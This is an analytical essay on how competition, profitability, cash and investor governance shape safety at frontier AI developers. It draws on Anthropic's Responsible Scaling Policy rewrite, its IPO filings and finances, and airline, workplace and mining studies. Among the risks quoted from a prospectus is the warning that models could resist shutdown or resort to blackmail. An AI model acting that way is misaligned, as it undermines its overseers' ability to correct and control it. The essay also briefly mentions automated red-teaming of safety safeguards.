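Suppose two equally capable developers are competing for a market worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the runner-up. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 60. If only one cuts its testing, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, but it also runs a 10 per cent risk of an accident that wipes out its gains. It can expect about 76, while its careful rival can expect 36. If both cut their testing, each can expect 54. Each developer is therefore better off cutting its testing whatever the other does, although both could expect more if both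 were careful. These figures exclude harm to outsiders.

The result depends on how much more first place is worth than second. If second place were worth 80, a developer that cut corners alone could expect only about 86, compared with 90 if both were careful, so it would have no reason to race. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the AI market. If customers switch easily, a lead is less durable, but falling behind is also costly.

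Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also improve safety. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". The evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible and could work on a developer with no revenue, since every developer needs skilled staff. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He says the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

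### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. The original version required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

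This pledge had exceptions, though many people understood it as unconditional. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version without the pledge. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But protection against governments stealing its models, previously part of its own plan, became a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals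 and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The company feared that if it stopped, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

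Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, because the research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

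Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason, which is that a penalty for finding dangerous capabilities can create pressure not to find them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that declaring that a model had passed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

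His account suggests a wider problem for market discipline. A developer that runs its own tests and suffers heavily for a bad result has a reason to avoid finding one, including when the penalty comes from customers or investors. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. That admission doesn't show that the ruling was wrong, but a company facing a costly pause is badly placed to make such a close judgement alone.

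Critics object most strongly to the broken expectation that Anthropic's policy would bind the company. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and argues that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Another points to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from going public. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal.

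thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company has given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Williams and Freund share some of this concern, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. On balance, though, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a pledge it would not have kept.

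The non-binding goals have led to at least some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before its target date. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal.

Other developers' safety policies have also failed to restrain them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent on that test, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. xAI had no pledge to pause that put it at a disadvantage against competitors, so competition may explain only part of why these policies are weak. Companies can also ignore their own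 rules because nobody enforces them.

### What the rewrite says about competition and money

The Pentagon's ultimatum in the dispute over military use of Claude is unlikely to have been the main cause of Anthropic's change. The change came in the same week as the Pentagon's deadline, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite concern its rivals much more than the date of its first profit, so the rewrite is better evidence for the race argument than for the effect of delay in the franchise model. Competition and delayed profits may be connected through funding. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate safety commitments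 that reduced their returns. A company with large profits could pay for a pause itself, while one that depends on new investment would have to raise money after telling investors that it had paused.

Karnofsky does not think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which, as in the example, each side gains by cutting corners but both would do better if neither did. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, a developer that sees no risk of an accident expects 60 whether both sides are careful or both cut corners, so it gains nothing from an agreement to be careful. If Karnofsky is right about these companies, one developer's promise to stop if the others stop would not be enough.

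*The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the rewrite, calls Anthropic's argument serious but draws a different conclusion from it. The commentary argues that if even a company known for caution would lose too much by stopping alone, others should also have the power to stop it. It compares AI with aviation, where a manufacturer's confidence in a new aircraft is not enough to put it into service. It concedes that regulators may not yet have the technical skill to make such decisions about AI.

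Anthropic has since shown that a company can hold back without a pledge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against any claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, many times.

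Pausing general release is still a smaller sacrifice than the old pledge, which covered training, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally to build the next one. Amodei still describes a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. He does want legislation to slow the most dangerous kinds of progress across the industry, as one would expect from someone who sees slowing down alone as a disadvantage.

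### Does a trillion-dollar valuation solve the problem?

An unprofitable company can still have a great deal to lose. Investors who value a loss-making developer at $1 trillion must expect very large profits eventually. In the franchise model, with a six-year wait, a 10 per cent discount rate and no risk of failure, that valuation implies profits of about $177 billion a year. With a 10 per cent yearly risk of failure, it implies about $740 billion a year. If these profits become less likely, the owners can lose money immediately through a fall in the value of their shares.

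Evidence from banking supports this more hopeful view. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley asked why American banks had taken more risk as competition increased. Deposit insurance had long let them gamble at the insurer's expense, but when rules limited competition, a bank that failed would lose a valuable charter (its licence to operate). Competition made charters less valuable and gambling more attractive. Keeley found that banks with a higher market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer.

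The argument has considerable force when applied to AI. Suppose the trillion-dollar developer could save $5 billion by skipping safety tests, but doing so would create a 20 per cent risk of an accident. It should run the tests if an accident would reduce its value by more than $25 billion, or 2.5 per cent. BP's value fell by far more than that after Deepwater Horizon, and even an unprofitable company has reason to avoid such a fall.

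But Keeley was studying the risk of bank failure, which destroys a bank's charter, whereas an AI developer can cause serious harm and remain in business. If criminals use its model to attack a hospital and nobody can establish which model they used, its valuation may not fall. Investors may also react little to an accident they can trace to the developer if they expect customers to stay and courts to award little. If the accident reduced the company's value by only 0.5 per cent, or $5 billion, the expected loss would be $1 billion and skipping the tests would be profitable.

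A high valuation can even add to the pressure to race, because it depends on investors' belief that the company will stay near the front. Suppose the tests would put the developer six months behind and cut its value by 5 per cent, or $50 billion. An accident would cut its value by 10 per cent, or $100 billion, but if the chance of an accident is 20 per cent, the expected loss is only $20 billion. An owner who wanted to protect the valuation would skip the tests.

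The largest harms also exceed what even this company could lose. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion. The owners could lose at most the company's value of $1 trillion, so their expected loss would be $1 billion. They would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion to remove the risk.

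## Safety records of firms short of money, and the accounts of AI developers

A company can be unprofitable because it is short of cash, because it spends more than it earns while investors make up the difference, or because it has nothing to sell yet. These conditions put different pressures on a manager deciding whether to pay for safety. A company short of cash may cut safety to pay an urgent bill, as in the earlier example of debt, while one with billions in the bank has no such need. Nearly all the evidence comes from firms that had customers and revenue but thin margins or heavy debts.

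### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared profits with accidents at 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She used each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) from the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not itself explain the low profit. Her model was:

expected accidents = D · e^(β·m + z)

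Here, D is the number of departures, m is the previous year's margin, and z stands for other influences such as flight length and Alaskan weather. Rose estimated β, the effect of profit, at −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) therefore goes with about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

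The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This counts against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She also looked at incidents from 1981 to 1986, meaning hazards that stopped short of an accident. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, but at large airlines higher margins were associated with more reported incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that government inspectors may give them less opportunity to cut back on safety.

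Rose could not tell from her data why profit mattered. When she included working capital (a measure of the money available for day-to-day operations) in her analysis, small airlines with more of it reported more incidents. This is the opposite of the expected result if cash shortages made airlines less safe, and Rose found it hard to interpret. Even among airlines, low profit and a shortage of cash may not have the same effect on safety.

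The effect of debt also depends on the airline's condition. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, 1997) argue that more debt could make an airline safer or less safe, because it affects how efficiently the airline invests and how tempted its owners are to gamble with lenders' money. They found that the investment effect was stronger at financially healthy airlines and the temptation to gamble was stronger at those in financial difficulty. Their data covered Canada from 1976 to 1987, according to a literature review by Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (*Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, 2024).

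*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites a 2013 finding by Phillips and Sertsios that airlines in financial distress mishandle more baggage and have fewer on-time arrivals. Passengers notice a missing suitcase at once, so these airlines let quality fall even where customers could see it. Hidden faults might be even easier to neglect. But inspectors check aircraft maintenance much more closely than baggage handling, so the finding is only indirect evidence about safety.

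### Injuries when cash runs short

Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries to workers across many American industries from 2002 to 2009. They matched government injury records for individual workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. The increase was 6.5 per cent for injuries that made a worker miss a day's work.

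Heavily indebted companies may have more injuries because they do more dangerous work, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday for profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent.

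This is the best evidence that a lack of cash can cause a firm to become less safe, although unobserved differences between the workplaces could still explain some of it. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value was 6.1 per cent lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. If the injuries caused that loss, companies short of cash were cutting safety even though it cost their owners money in the end. Having a valuable reputation to protect would then do little to stop a firm from cutting safety when it urgently needs cash.

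When a borrower breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains power over how the business is run and can push it to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that this pressure makes workplaces more dangerous. These lenders have the influence that Bliss and Flannery looked for in banking, and they use it to recover their loans.

### When good business brings more accidents

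Cohn and Wardlaw cite a contrary study by Filer and Golbe (2003), in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They object that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and breaches of safety rules in American metal mines increased substantially when world metal prices rose. Higher prices made each hour of production more valuable, so stopping work for safety cost more. Shocks that increased only a mine's cash flow reduced injuries, as in Cohn and Wardlaw's study. Price booms also brought in more cash, but the incentive to produce more usually outweighed the safety benefit of the extra money.

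Later airline studies are also mixed. Pérez-Granja and colleagues used quarterly data on 94 American airlines from 1991 to 2018. More profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, and their accidents killed fewer people. But once the model allowed for the many quarters without accidents, higher profits were associated with a larger expected number of accidents. Only 8 per cent of the quarters with an accident had more than one, so this last result rests on few cases. Of the ten earlier studies whose findings they list, six found a link between profit and safety and four did not. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, which covers 372 airlines in 70 countries, finds fewer accidents at profitable airlines.

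Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 suggests that a company's targets may matter as much for safety as its profits. According to Brigham Young University, airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. A plausible reason is that a small saving is most tempting to a manager who is just short of a target.

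### How far these results apply to AI developers

Cohn and Wardlaw come closest to observing a shortage of cash on its own. Rose observed low profits, which often accompany a cash shortage. None of these studies isolated companies that deliberately lose money while investors give them more than they can spend, and none followed firms without revenue. The result from Dionne and colleagues is the most relevant to a well-funded developer. If debt is dangerous mainly for airlines already in trouble, losses may likewise harm safety little while a company has plenty of cash.

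The size of the effects found in airlines and factories does not carry over to AI developers. Investigators can usually count plane crashes and trace their causes, which can be much harder for harm done with an AI model. Airlines and factories also operated under government safety inspection, so the studies measure the effect of financial pressure on firms already bound by safety rules. The same pressure could do more harm where the rules are weaker.

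The passengers and workers in these studies also dealt with the company that put them at risk. Passengers can choose another airline and workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, but the hospital patients in the earlier example can do neither.

### Anthropic's loss and its cash

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave outsiders their first full view of the company's finances. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. But $72.4 billion of that loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

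A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into shares now worth $1 billion. If the shares triple in value, the company owes the lender something worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although no money has left the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and about $965 billion in May (Hindustan Times, 2026). In the quarter that included the May valuation, Anthropic had a net loss of $66.3 billion and its first operating profit, of $974 million (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). The net loss was so large because the owners' stake had become much more valuable, which gave them more to protect.

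The operating result, which excludes these revaluations, was a loss of $693 million for the half-year. thezvi calls Anthropic profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period. This slightly overstates the case, because paying staff in shares uses no cash but is still a cost to the existing owners. But the cash flow is strong evidence that the company was not short of money.

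Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million. It blamed $5 billion of computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes costs such as share-based pay, fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent.

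The reason for the short-term contracts matters more for safety than the loss does. Anthropic said that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it expected to use more short-term capacity. Its situation looks much more like that of a mine during a price boom than that of an airline in distress. Safety tests use computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers, and that computing power is worth more when customers are waiting. Nobody has measured whether excess demand leads AI developers to test less, but the mining study gives a reason to worry about a developer whose sales are growing quickly.

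Anthropic is well funded. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its only debt was $6.2 billion in convertible notes held by Amazon. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees.

### What happens if growth stops

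Anthropic has also promised to spend far more money than it has. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that its commitments, almost all for computing, were $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of November 2 and $900.9 billion by the time of the share sale. They run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion in deals that Anthropic cannot cancel, including $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google.

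About $69.8 billion in payments falls due in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic's existing cash would cover almost twice that amount. The total due by the end of 2030 is $447.5 billion, so payments average about $116 billion a year over the remaining three and a quarter years. That is well above Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and its costs other than computing stayed at their 2026 rate of about $21 billion a year, the company would, by a rough calculation, take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030 and pay out about $536 billion. The gap of $192 billion would use up nearly all of the $211 billion it had after the share sale, and half its commitments would still be unpaid. If revenue fell by a quarter, the money would run out around the beginning of 2030.

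This assumes that Anthropic raises no more money, resells no spare capacity and signs no further contracts, so it is a test of the company's position, not a forecast. Still, commitments like these are much like debt, because the company has to pay them whether or not customers keep buying. A fall in revenue would also lower Anthropic's valuation, so its owners would have less to lose from an accident while its managers were under pressure to save cash. Anthropic would then begin to resemble the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study.

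### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's finances are much harder to judge. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which may happen in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot yet see its audited accounts. Its revenue is reportedly around $40 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times, but that figure probably dates from the summer and revenue has probably risen since.

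OpenAI's losses show up indirectly in Microsoft's accounts. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that in autumn 2025 Microsoft, which held 27 per cent of OpenAI, reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion to reflect OpenAI's losses. If Microsoft bore the losses in proportion to its stake, OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in three months, though tax and accounting rules could make the true figure quite different.

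DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025) reports a forecast from the same period that OpenAI would use up $14 billion of cash in 2026 and $115 billion in total by 2029. OpenAI was then expected to bring in $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Its sales have since grown enormously, and its computing costs probably have too, so the forecast is a poor guide to 2026.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it listed in June 2026, at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its AI business will also earn a large income from a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. xAI could therefore lose customers for Grok and still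 have money coming in, which makes those customers less able to discipline it.

The table compares these figures. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but figures for part of a year are normally unaudited. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

| Developer | Revenue | Profit or loss | Cash | Fixed commitments | Basis |
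|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | Net loss of $41.9bn | — | — | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2bn | Operating loss of $1.3bn; net loss of $104bn | $131.9bn, including short-term investments | $900.9bn by November | Company filings, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI | About $40bn a year, probably summer 2026 | Loss of roughly $11.5bn in one quarter of 2025 | No audited figure public | No audited figure public | Revenue from a press report with no named source; loss estimated from Microsoft's accounts |
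| xAI | About $3.1bn a month due from Anthropic at full capacity | Part of SpaceX's results | SpaceX raised about $86bn in June 2026 | Part of SpaceX's results | Anthropic's prospectus and press reports |

### Which developers are still far from profit

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that profits might be years away. This fitted Anthropic well at the time, since it had an operating loss of about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. A year later the loss was about 4 cents per dollar. Anthropic may still struggle to pay for its computing, but it no longer has to wait years to learn whether it can operate at a profit.

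OpenAI probably still fits the description of an unprofitable developer, although the evidence for its losses is old and indirect. It does have large revenues to protect. xAI's prospects depend on SpaceX, which can support it through years of losses if it chooses to. Google never fitted the description, because its AI work belongs to a company that already makes large profits.

The premise applies most fully to a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, the example Brundage and colleagues give. Such a company can have plenty of cash but little or no revenue, and none of the airline, factory or mining studies covers firms in that position. While its funding lasted, it would not need to cut safety to pay an urgent bill, but it would also have few or no sales to lose if it cut safety anyway.

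## What investors can see, demand and enforce

An AI developer with no customers still needs money, so its investors may be the only outsiders who can press it to be careful. They can examine the company before they invest, attach conditions to the money, sit on its board, vote at shareholder meetings, sell their shares, or charge more for new capital. Any of these could make a developer safer, but so far AI investors have mostly used them to protect the value of their holdings.

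### Questions and conditions before investing

Investors have the most bargaining power before they invest. A fund considering a private developer can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for test results, incident reports and security reviews that customers never see, then have its own experts check them.

AI investors ask about governance, though not always because they want more safety. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Both companies had unusual structures meant to let them put safety ahead of profit, and the investors worried that such a structure could wreck a valuable company.

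Investors can also pay in instalments and set conditions for each one. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it dependent on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances from June 2026. An instalment could also depend on an independent safety audit, but no investor in a frontier developer is publicly known to have required one.

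Investors appear able to demand outside verification of what a model can do when their own income depends on the result. Some of Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI were due to change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached that point.

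### OpenAI's board against its investors

A board can dismiss the chief executive, so investors who want a say usually ask for a seat on it. Altman helped design OpenAI's board so that investors would have little influence. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, and Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. Microsoft also offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, which could have left the directors in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

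This is the kind of influence Bliss and Flannery had trouble finding in banks, and the investors achieved it without a single vote. The board did not accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model, so the episode does not directly test how investors treat safety. But it suggests that directors with full legal authority can still lose if staff and investors oppose them. A board trying to stop a dangerous project would face the same difficulty.

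### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, which largely separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
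| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly large business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

There is only one Class F share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Any four of the seven founders can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. If every Class A share backed a proposal for an outside safety audit and four founders opposed it, the proposal would fail by 49.9 per cent to 50.1 per cent.

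The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share determines who gets the other three seats. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves but can choose directors who would. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a first stage in which the trust chose only one of five directors and would choose more as time passed or the company raised more money.

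Anthropic's governance structure protects management equally well from investors who want less safety and investors who want more. A large shareholder who wanted the company to cut its safety testing to catch up with a rival could not win a vote without the founders or replace most of the board without the trust. The same would be true of a shareholder who wanted it to stop training new models until outsiders had checked the existing ones.

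The outcome therefore depends on the founders and trustees. At the end of September each founder held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the price Anthropic later charged the public. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, but they still have a financial reason to fear both an accident and a delay that lets a competitor get ahead. The trustees have no such stake, so they need not worry about the share price, but they also lose no money if they fail to act.

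The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's usual rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they would also slow shareholders trying to replace a reckless board.

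Shareholders do have one legal tool that the founders cannot outvote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue if directors fail to do this, provided those shareholders together own at least $2 million of its shares (about 24,000 shares at $83 each). Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. People the company has harmed cannot bring such a case unless they own shares.

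### How shareholders have voted on AI

Votes at technology companies without a controlling owner are a better guide to what shareholders want. In December 2023 about 21 per cent of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of misinformation from AI. In February 2024 about 37 per cent at Apple supported a request from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43 per cent that June.

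These are respectable results for proposals that management opposed, but all three failed. Such proposals are usually only advisory, so a majority would not have forced the companies to do anything. The proposals also asked for reports on matters such as ethics and misinformation, a much smaller demand than delaying a dangerous model. The votes are more than two years old and came before the serious AI incidents of 2026, so support may have changed. At Anthropic, support from 43 per cent of the Class A votes would be only about 21 per cent of the total vote.

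At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, some shareholders identified the danger to children early but could not make the company act on it. For years activists tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The case is an imperfect guide to AI safety, because children's safety is a different problem from a model that helps someone attack a hospital, and it had already attracted a great deal of public attention.

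### Ninety-three pages of risks

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the important risks to buyers, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. Anthropic's October prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Many of these risks are much stranger than those in an ordinary prospectus. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says its models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. It also says that using AI to build better AI could produce new models faster than the company can evaluate them and add safeguards. Investors who read these warnings would struggle to claim they didn't know the technology may be dangerous.

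Investors can learn much less from the list about how well Anthropic controls the danger. An investor who was warned of a risk has a weaker case in court if it materialises, so a company has good reason to list every risk it can think of. A careful developer and a careless one could publish nearly the same 93 pages. The prospectus also carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. Accountants audit the annual accounts, but nobody does an equivalent check of the safety claims.

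The disclosures also concern harm to Anthropic's shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus presents job losses, rogue AI agents and other harms only as possible costs to the company. By that standard, a Claude-assisted attack on a hospital would matter much less if nobody could trace it to the model.

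Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compared the prospectus with his register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harm to everyone else. Companies would have to report, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. This statement would be more useful than another list of dangers, but if the company wrote it without an outside check, readers would again have to trust the company.

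### How the market received Anthropic

The warnings did not deter investors. On November 10 Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later it sold the shares for $83 each, having increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The sale was the largest initial public offering on record and raised about $81.3 billion. Almost $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

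Just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, tried to warn buyers by declaring that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the first day of trading. The shares opened that morning, November 19, at $111.50, a third above the offer price.

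Anthropic's shares soon fell from $97.17 at the first day's close to $81.91 at the close on November 24, below the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and reports that it added to concerns about high valuations and the cost of data centres. By December 3 the shares had risen above their debut price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). These swings are weak evidence of how investors judge the company's safety.

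The market's reaction on November 30 is more informative. Besides holding back new releases, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows people's intentions and values). It said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, a gain of roughly $100 billion if the company was worth $1.5 trillion.

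This is evidence that investors do not always punish a developer for slowing down. In the earlier example a six-month delay cut a developer's value by 5 per cent, whereas here the value rose after a six-week delay. But investors may have had other reasons to buy. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and buyers who believed them might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also notes that the company said no particular incident had caused the decision. A delay after a serious accident would be a worse sign to investors, and a year-long delay would cost the developer much more.

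### Does selling shares put pressure on a developer?

A worried shareholder can sell, but the sale does not take money out of the company. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold much of its stake in Anthropic to other investors for $884 million, and Anthropic had as much money to spend as before.

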